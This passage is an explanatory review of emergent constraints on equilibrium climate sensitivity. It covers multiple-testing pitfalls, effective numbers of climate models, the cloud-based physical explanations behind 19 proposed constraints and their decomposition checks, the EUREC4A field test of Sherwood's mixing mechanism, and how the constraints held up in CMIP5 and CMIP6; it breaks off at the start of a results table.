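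One or two of the strong correlations among the 41,741 candidates could still be real. The test only compares the number of strong correlations with the number expected by chance, and one or two real ones wouldn't raise the count enough to notice. The test is even less informative about weaker relationships. With 28 independent models, about 1,460 of the candidates should reach a correlation of 0.4 by luck, and a real predictor with a correlation of 0.4 would be lost among them. Caldwell and colleagues suspect that most real predictors are of this weaker kind, which a blind search is less able to find. A very high correlation would mean that a single feature of today's climate controls most of the difference in future warming, which they consider unlikely in such a complicated system.

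They still see a use for such searches, though the searches only supply hypotheses. Their list of the strongest correlations, the best of which involve the Southern Ocean, gives researchers somewhere to start looking for mechanisms. Williamson and colleagues make a similar case by analogy with long-distance links in weather, which researchers have found by statistical searching and few people would have guessed from theory.

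### How many models are there really?

Related models also matter when researchers test a single observable. Suppose 10 models give a correlation of 0.6, with a p-value of 0.07. Now add an exact copy of each model. The correlation is still 0.6, because each copy has the same values as its original, but M rises from 10 to 20 and the p-value falls to 0.005. The result now counts as "highly significant", although the copies added no information.

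Some modelling centres submit near-copies of other models, though none submits an exact copy. *A Representative Democracy to Reduce Interdependency in a Multi-Model Ensemble* (Sanderson, Knutti and Caldwell, 2015) found that over a quarter of 36 CMIP5 models used some version of the same atmosphere model. One model, FIO-ESM, had the same atmosphere, ocean, sea ice and land code as another, CCSM4, with a treatment of ocean waves added. Centres reuse code because writing a new component takes years, and a centre that wants to work on waves has no reason to write its own atmosphere first.

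Sanderson and colleagues counted the independent models by measuring how much each pair differed in simulating the present climate. A model unlike any other counted as one, two identical models counted as half each, and partial resemblance fell in between. The 36 models added up to 15.5 or 22.5, depending on how close two models had to be to count as similar. Removing ten of the most redundant models hardly changed the total. The paper concludes that the effective number is less than half the actual number, but this holds only for the lower figure.

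Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, had found even more redundancy in the previous generation. They mapped the errors of 24 CMIP3 models in 35 quantities, such as rainfall and surface temperature, removed the error pattern that the models had in common, and compared what was left. One of their two methods starts from a table of the correlations between every pair of models. The eigenvalues of that table, e₁, e₂ and so on, measure how much of the variation lies along each independent pattern, and the effective number of models is

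M_eff = (Σe)² / Σe²

Four unrelated models have four eigenvalues of 1, so M_eff is 16/4 = 4. If the four are two pairs of identical models, the eigenvalues are 2, 2, 0 and 0, and M_eff is 16/8 = 2. For the 24 real models, M_eff was about 7.5, and the other method gave about 9. Pennell and Reichler estimated that one more model would add 1 to 1.5 per cent more information, compared with about 4 per cent if the models were independent. Models from different centres also resembled each other.

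These estimates are hard to reconcile, partly because they measure different things. Two models can have similar errors in today's rainfall and still respond differently to CO2. In the comparison by Sanderson and colleagues, CCSM4 and a successor came out as closely related, although they differ significantly in how they treat cloud droplets and airborne particles. The estimate of 24 out of 28 is more relevant here because it comes from correlations with ECS, but it is a rough reading from a graph, so nobody has a single correct number to put into the t formula.

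The number of models treated as independent can determine whether a result counts as significant. A correlation of 0.5 across 28 models has a p-value of 0.007 if all of them are independent, and 0.07 if they are equivalent to only 14 independent models.

A small effective sample also makes real relationships harder to detect. If the true correlation is 0.5 and there are 15 independent models, the ordinary 5 per cent test will detect it only about half the time. Small samples also make correlations unstable, as Caldwell, Zelinka and Klein (2017) found in *Evaluating Emergent Constraints on Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity* while checking 19 proposed constraints. They had originally left out CMIP5 models that failed a quality check on one of their calculations, but later included them. Seventeen of the correlations barely changed, but one weakened from −0.63 to −0.29 and another rose from 0.05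 to 0.38. Both versions of the ensemble were defensible, so a paper on either of those two constraints could have reached a different conclusion because of a decision unrelated to the constraint.

### When a whole field does the searching

Few climate scientists run through 41,741 candidates, but the same arithmetic applies to a handful. If someone tests k unrelated and independent observables at the 5 per cent level, the probability that at least one passes is

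1 − 0.95ᵏ

For five observables that is 23 per cent, and for 14 it is just over half. The chance is the same whether one person tries all five or five groups try one each. Caldwell and colleagues (2017) describe how a research community can mine data in this way without meaning to. Scientists notice and report strong correlations, and tend not to mention the ideas that failed. Even if each published test is honest, the literature will overstate the evidence, because readers never learn how many attempts failed. Nobody can apply the correction either, since it depends on the number of attempts.

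The 23 per cent is the probability of a false alarm when none of the five observables is any good, not the probability that a particular published constraint is false. Caldwell and colleagues blur the two, and Williamson and colleagues do something similar when they say, admittedly loosely, that about one in ten constraints mined at 90 per cent confidence will be invalid. The share of discoveries that are false depends on how many of the candidates were real. Suppose researchers test 1,000 observables at the 10 per cent level, and the 10 that are real all pass. About 99 of the other 990 will pass too, so about nine in ten of the discoveries will be false.

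Researchers can also make several attempts at one hypothesis. Williamson and colleagues warn about p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until the p-value is low enough. A researcher might have good reason to think that rainfall is related to some future change, but rainfall statistics can describe short downpours, seasons or decades. Trying several of these and reporting the best is a small search, even though the hypothesis came first. Switching to a one-sided test after seeing the sign of the correlation has a similar effect, because it halves the p-value.

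### If the prediction came first

One reply is that none of this applies to a relationship that somebody predicted before looking at the models, because there was only one candidate and an ordinary test should be enough. Caldwell and colleagues agree in their 2014 paper that "a simple t test is sufficient" if the physical explanation prompted the test. If the correlation came first, they think statistics can do much less to separate real relationships from accidents.

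This is logically right, because the 41,741 correlations that other people might have calculated have no bearing on whether a specific prediction came true. But it supports fewer published constraints than it seems to. The single test still has to use a realistic number of independent models, as the correlation of 0.5 above showed. The prediction also has to be specific. "Models with more low cloud will warm more" allows many tests, because the researcher can still choose the region, the season and the definition of low cloud. And if twenty groups each make one specific prediction and only the successful ones publish, readers again can't tell how many tests were run.

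It is also hard for an outsider to know whether the correlation or its explanation came first. Nowack and Watson-Parris (2025), in *Why all emergent constraints are wrong but some are useful*, point out that the climate system is so interconnected that some real mechanism will probably explain at least part of any correlation found by searching. A plausible explanation is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, because many chance correlations would have one too. They want quantitative out-of-sample tests of each relationship, in addition to physical arguments.

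Caldwell and colleagues (2017) instead favour giving up formal significance tests and relying on an "undeniable physical explanation", because nobody can reliably count the failed attempts. Such an explanation must be much more than plausible, and few constraints have one. Caldwell's team says most published constraints lack even a satisfying explanation.

The two positions differ less than they seem to, because an explanation becomes hard to deny mainly by passing tests it could have failed. A theory that predicts only that x and y are related can hardly fail, given enough choices of x. One that predicts the sign of the correlation will be right half the time by luck, but one that predicts the slope, as the explanation for the snow constraint did, is much less likely to be. Williamson and colleagues suggest using the ensemble to test such predictions.

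The t test is still useful for rejecting weak candidates. Caldwell and colleagues used it this way in 2017. They chose a lenient 90 per cent level and treated every model as independent, so any constraint that failed was clearly not significant. On the data from the original studies, 18 of the 19 proposed constraints passed. Researchers seldom propose a constraint without a strong correlation, so most would have passed whether or not they were real.

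## Which observables have been proposed, and do their explanations hold?

Caldwell and colleagues examined 19 constraints on ECS, and a lenient significance test did little to separate the sound ones from chance correlations. The physical explanations are more useful because a good one implies which process should produce the correlation, and sometimes where on Earth, and researchers can check both in the models. Most of the explanations involve clouds, and most of the proposed constraints fall into five families.

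### The seasons as a small experiment

The oldest proposed observable is the size of the seasonal temperature swing. Each hemisphere gets far more sunlight in summer than in winter, and its surface warms and cools in response. Covey and colleagues (2000) and Knutti and colleagues (2006) suggested that a model with a large swing between January and July is generally sensitive to changes in its energy balance, so it should also warm more when CO2 rises.

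Hall and Qu used similar reasoning for snow, where it works because snow reacts quickly to a change in temperature. The ocean takes years to adjust, and slow changes in its currents also affect surface temperature, so the seasons show only part of the response. Caldwell and colleagues therefore expected a weak relationship at best. Covey's team found a correlation of 0.40 across 17 early models, but two later ensembles gave −0.36 and 0.35. Theirs was the only constraint that failed the lenient test. Knutti's team used many versions of a single model, so their relationship may hold only for that model.

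### Where the clouds are today

Volodin (2008) noticed that the more sensitive CMIP3 models had less cloud over the tropics and more over the southern mid-latitudes. Across 18 models, the difference in cloud cover between the two regions had a correlation of −0.82 with ECS. Schlund and colleagues calculated the same difference for CMIP5 and found that tropical cloud cover was 34 percentage points lower than southern mid-latitude cover in IPSL-CM5A-LR, which has an ECS of 4.1 °C, but 2.5 points higher in GISS-E2-R, which has an ECS of 2.1 °C.

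Volodin's explanation infers the effect of warming over time from differences between latitudes. From the southern mid-latitudes to the equator, the sea gets warmer and cloud cover falls. If the warmth causes this decline, a place that warms should also lose cloud, and models with a steeper decline across latitudes should lose more. Caldwell and colleagues call this logic dubious because large-scale winds also affect cloud cover at each latitude.

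Siler and colleagues (2017) refined the idea by mapping how much sunlight each model's clouds reflect. Models whose clouds strongly amplified warming tended to have dim clouds over water warmer than 27 °C and bright ones over water colder than 14 °C. These patterns occur together partly because modellers adjust their clouds until the global average matches satellite measurements, so a model with too little cloud over warm water ends up with too much over cold water. As the area of warm water grows, dim clouds replace brighter ones. The refinement did not strengthen the correlation, which was 0.54 in CMIP5, compared with −0.60 for Volodin's simpler index.

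In many models, cloud cover over the Southern Ocean increases as the climate warms, which limits the warming. Trenberth and Fasullo (2010) argued that this increase is possible only because the models start with far too little cloud there. A model with realistic clouds has less room for an increase, so it should warm more. Their observable was the energy balance of the whole southern hemisphere, which correlated with ECS at −0.73 in 13 CMIP3 models. Grise and colleagues (2015) found that the correlation came as much from subtropical clouds as from the Southern Ocean. The link to the Southern Ocean appeared only in models whose subtropical clouds were too bright, and seems to be a side effect of tuning.

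Klein and colleagues (2013) gave models one score for how well they reproduced satellite measurements of cloud amount and another for cloud height and thickness. In nine CMIP5 models, the two scores had correlations of −0.71 and −0.74 with ECS, among the strongest of all 19, but nobody has explained why the scores correlate with ECS.

### Humidity and the tropical circulation

In the Hadley circulation, air rises near the equator, flows towards the poles at high altitude, sinks in the subtropics and returns near the surface. The rising branch is humid and rainy and the sinking branch is dry, so errors in a model's humidity or rainfall may reveal errors in its circulation, which affects its clouds.

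Fasullo and Trenberth (2012) calculated the correlation between humidity and ECS at each latitude and height in 16 CMIP3 models. They picked the two regions where it was strongest, one in the dry sinking air south of the equator (−0.81) and one in the moist rising air near it (0.65). This kind of search can produce strong correlations by chance, and Caldwell and colleagues found no mechanism that would predict even their sign. They consider the two regions "almost certainly spurious", although humidity across the whole tropics may still be informative.

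Su and colleagues (2014) compared each model's humidity profile across the whole tropics with satellite data, and found that how closely the two matched correlated with ECS. Part of their explanation is reasonable, since clouds should change when the circulation around them changes. But a constraint also needs a link between today's circulation and its future change, and Caldwell and colleagues found that link unclear.

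Tian (2015) used a well-known model error, a second band of heavy rain that many models produce south of the equator in the Pacific. Models with more rain there tend to have a lower ECS (a correlation of −0.64 across 44 models). Tian linked the rain to errors in moisture, clouds and circulation, but the explanation of how those errors relate to future warming is loose.

Lipat and colleagues (2017) have the most specific argument in this family. Their observable is the latitude of the Hadley circulation's southern edge in the southern summer. As the climate warms, the edge moves towards the pole, and less cloudy subtropical conditions replace cloudy mid-latitude ones between roughly 28°S and 48°S. If the edge is already far south in a model, much of that zone already has subtropical clouds, so there is less cloud to lose. Models with an edge closer to the equator should therefore warm more,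 and they do, though the correlation is only −0.48.

### Low clouds over a warmer sea

Low clouds over the ocean have an unusually large effect on Earth's energy balance. They cover wide areas and reflect a lot of sunlight, but trap little heat because their tops are nearly as warm as the sea. Three groups measured how these clouds respond when the water below them is warmer than usual.

Qu and colleagues (2013) studied stratocumulus, the flat sheets of cloud that cover parts of the subtropical oceans. They wrote the change in low cloud cover, C, as

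ΔC = (∂C/∂T) ΔT + (∂C/∂I) ΔI

Here T is the sea surface temperature and I is the strength of the inversion, a layer of warmer air that caps the clouds. ∂C/∂T is the change in cloud cover per degree when I is held fixed, and ∂C/∂I is the change per unit of I when T is held fixed. Qu's team estimated both from year-to-year variations in today's climate.

Qu's team had not proposed this as a constraint on ECS. Caldwell and colleagues made it one by dropping the lid term, which Qu's team had found less important, and dividing by ΔT. The cloud change per degree of future warming is then roughly ∂C/∂T, which researchers can measure now. Getting from there to ECS requires three approximations: warming in these regions stands in for global warming, low cloud cover for the whole cloud feedback, and the cloud feedback for ECS.

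Using simulations fine enough to resolve the turbulence inside clouds, Bretherton and Blossey (2014) offered a reason why clouds should respond to a century of warming as they do to a warm year. In warmer air, a cloud with the same amount of liquid water carries more vapour upward. This draws more dry air in through the cloud top and thins the cloud. The process is much faster than the year-to-year variations that Qu's team measured, so it should work the same way over a year and over a century. However, no one had yet shown that the far coarser climate models lose cloud for this reason.

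Zhai and colleagues (2015) relied on the same mechanism but used the seasonal response over oceans between 20° and 40° latitude where air is sinking. They did not separate out the effect of the lid. Brient and Schneider (2016) measured how much sunlight the clouds reflect instead of how much area they cover. They used the quarter of the tropical ocean with the driest air above it and removed the seasonal cycle.

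For Brient and Schneider's observable, Schlund and colleagues calculated that reflectivity falls by 2.45 per cent per degree of sea warming in HadGEM2-ES (ECS 4.6 °C) and rises by 1.18 per cent per degree in GISS-E2-H (ECS 2.3 °C). There are exceptions, such as MRI-CGCM3, where reflectivity falls by 1.08 per cent per degree although the ECS is only 2.6 °C.

### Mixing that dries the cloud layer

The best-known cloud constraint comes from Sherwood, Bony and Dufresne (2014), in *Spread in model climate sensitivity traced to atmospheric convective mixing*. Their mechanism has five steps:

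1. Evaporation moistens the boundary layer, the lowest kilometre or two of air over the ocean, where most low clouds form.

2. Air leaves this layer by two routes. In deep storms it rises to great heights and most of its vapour falls back as rain. By the shallow route it spreads out only a few kilometres up and keeps much more of its vapour. The shallow route therefore removes a lot of moisture from the boundary layer for very little rain.

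3. The atmosphere's energy budget limits how fast global evaporation and rainfall can grow, to about 2 per cent per degree of warming. Shallow mixing has no such tight limit. Warmer air holds more vapour, so if the shallow circulation keeps its strength, it carries away 5 to 7 per cent more moisture per degree.

4. Drying then grows faster than the supply of moisture. The boundary layer can sustain less cloud, and the ocean absorbs more sunlight.

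5. Because the drying grows by a percentage, the effect is larger in a model that already mixes strongly.

An example with invented numbers shows why the last step matters. Suppose evaporation supplies 100 units of moisture, and shallow mixing removes 20 units in one model and 60 in another. After 4 °C of warming, evaporation has risen by about 8 units in both. Shallow drying grows by 6 per cent per degree, so it has risen by about 5 units in the first model and 16 in the second. The extra evaporation more than offsets the extra drying in the first model, but offsets only about half of it in the second.

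Mixing happens in two ways in a climate model, so Sherwood and colleagues needed two indices. Some of it takes place inside a single grid box, where the parameterizations handle it and the standard output does not record it. They inferred its strength from the air about 3 km up, in the tropical regions where air rises fastest. Air that arrived there by the shallow route should be cool and humid, while air that went up in a storm and sank again should be warm and dry. Their index is

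S = (ΔR/100 − ΔT/9)/2

where ΔR and ΔT are the differences in relative humidity (in percentage points) and temperature (in degrees) between about 3 km and about 1.5 km. If the higher air is 20 points less humid and 9 degrees colder, S is (−0.20 + 1.00)/2 = 0.40.

The rest of the mixing comes from winds that the model does compute. The index D is the ratio of shallow to deep overturning over the tropical eastern Pacific and Atlantic, and it varies by a factor of four among the models. Its correlation with S is 0.01, so the two indices capture different aspects of model design. Each index accounts for about a quarter of the variance in ECS across 43 models, and their sum accounts for about half (a correlation of 0.68).

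Sherwood and colleagues also tested the middle of the chain, which few other proposals allow. In nine models with the necessary output, they compared the present climate with one about 4 °C warmer. The drying of the boundary layer by small-scale convection increased by 6 to 30 per cent, while evaporation typically increased by 8 per cent. The drying increased most in models with a high S. They estimate that it would have to vary across models by about 3 watts per square metre per degree to explain the spread in cloud feedback, and that small-scale mixing alone provides roughly that much variation. This estimate relies on the sensitivity of clouds to moisture found in experiments with other models.

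Estimates for the real atmosphere put S near the middle of the model range and D close to the top. Together they implied an ECS of about 4 °C, with a lower limit of about 3 °C, and all 15 models with an ECS below 3 °C mixed less than the observations indicate. The high estimate depends mainly on D, which is less certain than S because it requires vertical winds, which Sherwood's team had to take from reanalyses. Weather balloons can measure the temperature and humidity needed for S.

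Brient and colleagues (2015) added a competing process, in which turbulence carries moisture from the sea surface up into the clouds and offsets some of the drying. They argued that clouds sit lower in models where drying has more influence relative to turbulence. Their observable is the share of low clouds found in the lowest few hundred metres of the atmosphere, over tropical oceans where air sinks gently. Models with a larger share should lose more cloud.

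The table lists the constraints from the five families. Most of the ECS figures come from a compilation by Schlund and colleagues. A dash means that neither they nor Caldwell's team gives an ECS figure.

| Constraint | Observable | Proposed reason | Implied ECS (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covey; Knutti | Seasonal swing in temperature | Seasons and CO2 both change the energy balance | – |
| Volodin | Tropical minus southern mid-latitude cloud cover | Clouds thin with warmth over time as they do across latitudes | 3.6 ± 0.4 |
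| Siler | Cloud brightness over warm and cold water | Dim warm-water clouds spread as the sea warms | – |
| Trenberth | Energy balance of the southern hemisphere | Models with too little cloud there have room to gain it | – |
| Klein (two) | Errors in cloud amount, height and thickness | None | – |
| Fasullo (two) | Humidity in a dry and a moist tropical region | None clear enough to test | – |
| Su | Error in the tropical humidity profile | Clouds follow the Hadley circulation | About 4, lower limit 3 |
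| Tian | Excess rain south of the equator | Shared errors in rain, clouds and circulation | 4.0 |
| Lipat | Southern edge of the Hadley circulation | An edge nearer the equator leaves more cloud to lose | – |
| Qu | Low cloud cover per degree of sea warming, year to year | Dry air thins clouds faster over warm water | – |
| Zhai | The same, by season | As for Qu | 3.9 ± 0.45 |
| Brient and Schneider | Low-cloud reflectivity per degree of sea warming | As for Qu | 4.0, below 2.3 very unlikely |
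| Sherwood (S, D and their sum) | Shallow mixing | Drying grows faster than evaporation | About 4, lower limit 3 (from the sum) |
| Brient shallowness | Share of low clouds that are very low | Drying outweighs moistening by turbulence | Above the CMIP5 average |

The remaining constraint of the 19, proposed by Cox and colleagues (2018), uses the variability of global temperature and implies a lower ECS of 2.8 ± 0.6 °C.

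### Splitting a correlation into its sources

If an observable predicts ECS because it governs low clouds, its correlation with ECS should come from low clouds, not from forcing, snow or water vapour. Caldwell and colleagues found a way to check this.

They first divided λ into parts, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, that add up to the total. The parts are the extra heat that any warmer body radiates, water vapour, the way warming varies with height (the lapse rate), snow and ice, and clouds. For CMIP5 they divided clouds again, into an effect on sunlight and an effect on outgoing heat. Since ECS is F/λ, a model's ECS is approximately the value for an average model plus a series of corrections:

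ECS ≈ F̄/λ̄ + F′/λ̄ − (F̄/λ̄²)(λ₁′ + λ₂′ + …)

A bar marks the average over the models, and a dash marks one model's departure from that average. Suppose the averages are 3.9 for F and 1.3 for λ, which gives an ECS of 3.0 °C, and one model has a forcing 0.3 below average and clouds that reduce λ by 0.2. The forcing correction is −0.3/1.3 = −0.23 °C and the cloud correction is 0.2 × 3.9/1.69 = +0.46 °C, which brings the estimated ECS to 3.23 °C. The exact formula gives 3.6/1.1 = 3.27 °C, so the approximation is off by 0.04 °C. The team tracked errors like this as separate terms and found that they contributed little.

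Each correction is now a quantity in degrees, T, with one value per model. The correlation between an observable X and ECS is a weighted sum of its correlations with these corrections:

corr(X, ECS) = Σⱼ [σ(Tⱼ)/σ(ECS)] × corr(X, Tⱼ)

where σ is the standard deviation across models and j runs over the corrections and error terms. The weight in square brackets is large when a process makes the models disagree a lot about ECS. In CMIP5 it averages 1.22 for clouds, 0.62 for forcing, 0.43 for water vapour and lapse rate together, and 0.32 for snow and ice.

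The cloud weight can exceed 1 because other terms partly cancel the cloud term. For example, models with strongly amplifying clouds tend to have weaker forcing. Some of this relationship may be an artefact of the 150-year regression, in which forcing and λ are the intercept and slope of the same fitted line, so an error in one affects the other.

The same algebra can split the correlation by region. Each global correction is an average over grid boxes, so the team could calculate each box's contribution to the correlation and map the results.

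### One that passes and one that doesn't

Brient and Schneider's constraint has a correlation of 0.71 with ECS in CMIP5, with its sign reversed so that a positive number means higher sensitivity. Clouds contribute 0.87 to this correlation, forcing −0.20 and everything else 0.04. The cloud contribution comes mainly through reflected sunlight, as the explanation requires, and the subtropical eastern oceans contribute more than they do for other constraints. Caldwell and colleagues count this as a pass, although rising air near the equator also contributes a lot, which the explanation does not predict.

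Lipat's constraint has a correlation of 0.46, again with the sign reversed. The breakdown by process is even cleaner, with clouds contributing 0.39, forcing 0.07 and everything else about zero. But Lipat's argument concerns one band of latitudes, where the edge of the Hadley circulation moves over cloudy ocean. That band contributes more than it does for other constraints, but most of the correlation comes from elsewhere. Unless someone can explain how the southern edge of the circulation affects clouds deep in the tropics, the argument accounts for only a minor part of the correlation. The constraint fails the regional check, and the team's overall verdict is "uncertain".

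Sherwood's S should be related to climate sensitivity through the sunlight that low clouds reflect, but in CMIP5 the correlation came mainly from other contributions to sensitivity.

The regional check was stricter for some constraints than for others. Sherwood's D has a correlation of 0.40, made up of 0.46 from clouds, −0.15 from forcing and 0.09 from the rest. D is measured in the eastern Pacific and Atlantic, but the western Pacific contributes more to the cloud term than either. D still passed the check because its explanation does not specify where the clouds should thin. Lipat and colleagues made a more precise prediction, which could fail the check in more ways.

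### The verdicts on 19 constraints

Caldwell and colleagues used the decomposition and also asked whether the constraint had a mechanism clear enough to test and whether the correlation held in a different ensemble.

| Verdict | Constraints | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Supported (4) | Sherwood D, Brient shallowness, Zhai, Brient and Schneider | The correlation comes mainly from the proposed process |
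| Doubtful (6) | Covey, Trenberth, both Fasullo constraints, Sherwood S, Sherwood's sum of S and D | The correlation changed with the ensemble or came from the wrong source |
| No testable explanation (6) | Volodin, Siler, both Klein constraints, Su, Tian | There is nothing specific to check |
| Ambiguous (3) | Lipat, Qu, Cox | See below |

The three ambiguous cases have different problems. Lipat's correlation comes largely from the wrong region. Cox's explanation does not involve any particular feedback, so the decomposition cannot test it. In Qu's constraint, changes in the amount of stratocumulus contribute in the expected direction, but changes in how strongly the clouds scatter light cancel that contribution.

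The strength of a constraint's correlation was a poor guide to whether its explanation held. Two of the supported constraints, Sherwood's D and Brient's shallowness, have correlations of only 0.40 and 0.38 in CMIP5. Klein's two scores have correlations above 0.7 in size but remain unexplained. Sherwood's sum has a correlation of 0.65, but the team rejected it because half of it is the unsupported S. That rejection affects the published estimate of about 4 °C, which came from the sum. D alone still implies a high ECS, since only models with an ECS above 3.4 °C agree with the observations.

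### Why so many observables track the same clouds

Nearly every observable that predicts ECS well across these models is related to their clouds, because the formula gives the cloud term a large weight. A correlation of 0.9 with the snow and ice term would add only 0.9 × 0.32 = 0.29 to an observable's correlation with ECS, while a correlation of 0.6 with the cloud term would add 0.73. The sunlight that low clouds reflect matters most, because the models differ most in how it changes.

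Qu and colleagues (2018) generated a few thousand random observables that happened to correlate well with ECS, and found that these too could be linked statistically to the feedback from reflected sunlight (quoted in Lewis, 2018, *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity in global climate models, Part 1*). Random numbers have no physical connection to clouds, but a list that resembles the models' sensitivities will also resemble their cloud feedbacks.

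This weakens the decomposition as a test. It can expose a constraint that should work through snow but actually works through clouds, but it is much less able to expose a false explanation that involves low clouds, because a chance correlation with ECS would probably come from low clouds too. Maps have a similar limitation, since Caldwell and colleagues found that the same regions dominate for every constraint they mapped. The test has some power, as the failure of S shows, but "supported" means that a constraint has passed a check that some chance correlations would also pass.

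The constraints also overlap. When Caldwell's team compared them in pairs, 64 pairs were significantly correlated, against about 15 expected by chance. Some of this is unavoidable, because two observables that both correlate with ECS will tend to correlate with each other. If each correlates with ECS at 0.7 and they are otherwise unrelated, they will correlate with each other at 0.49. But the constraints most closely related to ECS were not clearly the ones most closely related to each other, so the team concluded that shared physics must also contribute.

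They judged that the Volodin and Siler constraints, which have a correlation of 0.8, describe one mechanism, and that the Zhai constraint and the Brient and Schneider constraint describe another. The constraints involving southern clouds (Volodin, Siler, Trenberth and Lipat) all have correlations of at least 0.5 with each other. Finer groupings are hard to establish because each pair of constraints shares a different set of models, in some cases only seven.

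Twelve papers that agree on a high ECS may therefore contain far fewer than twelve independent pieces of evidence. If four independent constraints each had an error of 0.6 °C, averaging them would reduce the error to 0.3 °C. If their errors had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging would reduce it only to 0.47 °C, and if they all measured the same thing and shared the same error, averaging would not reduce it at all.

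### Four supported constraints, all fairly high

As originally published, all four supported constraints imply an ECS above the CMIP5 average, with estimates near 4 °C from Zhai and from Brient and Schneider. The IPCC's 2021 best estimate is 3 °C, and the top of its likely range is 4 °C. Caldwell and colleagues found the agreement worrying, because people could previously dismiss the tendency towards high values as a feature of unchecked constraints.

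They gave two possible interpretations of this agreement. If the four constraints are imperfect measurements of one process, their agreement makes the result for that process more reliable. If they capture different processes, each describes only part of ECS and researchers would have to add the parts together, so one constraint could imply a high ECS and another a low one without either being wrong. All four concern tropical low clouds, and three of them correlate significantly with each other, which favours the first interpretation. But many processes affect tropical low clouds. Brient's shallowness grew out of Sherwood's ideas, yet its correlation with Sherwood's D is −0.3, so the two are unlikely to be measuring the same thing.

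The verdicts are also uncertain, because a true constraint can fail in a small sample as easily as a false one can pass. The correlation for Qu's constraint weakened from −0.63 to −0.29 when the team added the models it had first left out. A change of that size is not unusual. If the true correlation were −0.6, about 95 per cent of samples of 16 independent models would give a value between −0.15 and −0.85. So the weak result does not show that Qu's constraint is wrong, and the closely related constraints of Zhai and of Brient and Schneider both passed.

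Including those models raised the correlation for Brient's shallowness, one of the four supported constraints, from 0.05 to 0.38. Without them, that constraint would have had almost no correlation to explain, and Qu's would have looked much stronger. The list of four depends partly on the team's decision to include them, and the team calls all its verdicts tentative.

Lewis concludes from the low pass rate that results from emergent constraints deserve considerable scepticism. That is fair for the published collection as a whole, though "four out of 19" sounds worse than the result was. Of the other 15, six had no explanation to test and three were ambiguous, so the team found positive reasons to doubt only six.

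### A test of the mixing explanation in real clouds

The decomposition shows how a constraint works inside models, but it cannot show whether real clouds behave the same way. Vogel, Albright and colleagues (2022) tested the mixing explanation in *Strong cloud–circulation coupling explains weak trade cumulus feedback*, using measurements from EUREC4A, a field campaign near Barbados in January and February 2020. Sandrine Bony, one of the three scientists who proposed the mechanism in 2014, co-wrote the study.

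The campaign studied trade cumulus, the small puffy clouds that cover much of the subtropical ocean. One aircraft flew circles 220 km across at an altitude of about 10 km and dropped more than 800 instruments, which measured wind, temperature and humidity as they fell. The team used these measurements to calculate M, the rate at which clouds carry air out of the layer beneath them. A second aircraft flew near the cloud base and used radar and a laser to measure how much of the area the clouds covered. If mixing dries clouds, periods with a large M should have had drier air and less cloud.

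Cloud cover at cloud base increased with M (correlation 0.72), while humidity was almost uncorrelated with M (−0.08). Vogel and colleagues explain this by splitting M into two parts. One part balances dry air that turbulence pulls down from above, and it is associated with lower humidity, as the mixing explanation requires. The other part comes from air that rises and sinks over areas a couple of hundred kilometres across. This part is associated with higher humidity, because the air tends to rise where it is already moist. The two parts varied by similar amounts, and their effects on humidity cancelled out.

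Of the ten climate models the team then examined, only one reproduced the strong positive relationship between mixing and cloud. In the four models where trade cumulus amplified warming the most, the relationship was negative or very weak. *Cloud transition across the daily cycle illuminates model responses of trade cumuli* (2023), a separate study of daily cycles, also found that models with realistic behaviour tend to predict a weak feedback from these clouds.

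Vogel and colleagues say that their data refute the mixing explanation for trade cumulus, and with it an important argument for a high ECS. A little more caution is warranted, because the main correlations rest on about a dozen three-hour periods in one month, and because the team compared more and less mixing in today's climate, whereas Sherwood's argument concerns how drying grows as the climate warms. Vogel's team replies that in the models the relationships over three hours closely match those over months, which suggests that the same fast processes operate over longer periods. They also chose Barbados because its clouds resemble those across the trade-wind regions, but Sherwood's mechanism was meant to apply more widely, including to mid-latitude storms, which the campaign did not sample.

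None of this affects the correlation between D and ECS across models. Models that mix more may well lose more cloud for the reason Sherwood's team gave, even if real trade cumulus does not. But a constraint's explanation must also hold on Earth, so the Barbados measurements count against both D and Brient's shallowness. The other two supported constraints, one from Zhai and one from Brient and Schneider, do not depend on shallow mixing, but they share a mechanism.

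## Did the constraints hold in a new generation of models?

A chance correlation could pass the checks on physical explanations, partly because those checks mostly used the same models in which researchers had found the correlation. A new generation of models provides a harder, out-of-sample test. Researchers have run this test on a large scale twice, with CMIP5 and then CMIP6, and most constraints did much worse than their original papers suggested.

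### Five older constraints meet CMIP5

Five of the 19 constraints that Caldwell and colleagues examined predate CMIP5, so they computed those five for the newer models. The team also recomputed them for the CMIP3 models with enough data.

| Constraint | Original correlation with ECS | Recomputed for CMIP3 | CMIP5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volodin | −0.82 | −0.42 | −0.60 |
| Trenberth | −0.73 | −0.56 | −0.22 |
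| Fasullo, dry region | −0.81 | −0.78 | −0.26 |
| Fasullo, moist region | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| Covey | 0.40 | −0.36 | 0.35 |

Only Volodin's constraint passed. Its weak result in the recomputed CMIP3 column comes from just 12 models, whose ECS values are also uncertain. Two standard sets of ECS estimates for the CMIP3 models have a correlation of only 0.63.

Fasullo and Trenberth had picked two patches of high correlation. In CMIP5 the moist patch disappeared, and the dry one weakened and moved closer to the surface, so the original box no longer captured it. This usually happens when researchers draw a box around the highest values on a noisy map. The Trenberth constraint failed because its link to the Southern Ocean depended on overly bright subtropical clouds, which most CMIP3 models had but only about half of the CMIP5 models did.

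Covey's seasonal constraint counts as a failure because its sign changed between ensembles, but Caldwell and colleagues acknowledge that a relationship this weak could be real and still fail in samples this small.

Even a real relationship will usually look weaker in a new ensemble if only statistically significant results are published. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5 and many groups test it, each with 16 independent models. Only groups that find a correlation of about 0.5 or more will get a p-value below 0.05, and their correlations will average about 0.64. If only those groups publish, the next ensemble will tend to give a lower value, near 0.5, and the constraint will seem to have weakened. This selection effect can explain a modest drop, but not a fall from −0.81 to −0.26.

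### Eleven constraints on both generations

In the larger test, published in 2020, Schlund and colleagues took 11 published constraints, all older than CMIP6, and computed each one in the same way for up to 28 CMIP5 models and up to 42 CMIP6 models. They used the same real-world measurements both times, so any change in the results had to come from the models. They chose these 11 because ESMValTool already contained the code for them, so they at least did not select constraints they expected to succeed or fail.

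In the table, "Tian humidity" is a second index from Tian's paper. This index compares humidity errors north and south of the equator in the tropical Pacific. The last two columns give the implied ECS with its 66 per cent range.

| Constraint | R², CMIP5 | R², CMIP6 | p, CMIP5 | p, CMIP6 | ECS from CMIP5 (°C) | ECS from CMIP6 (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
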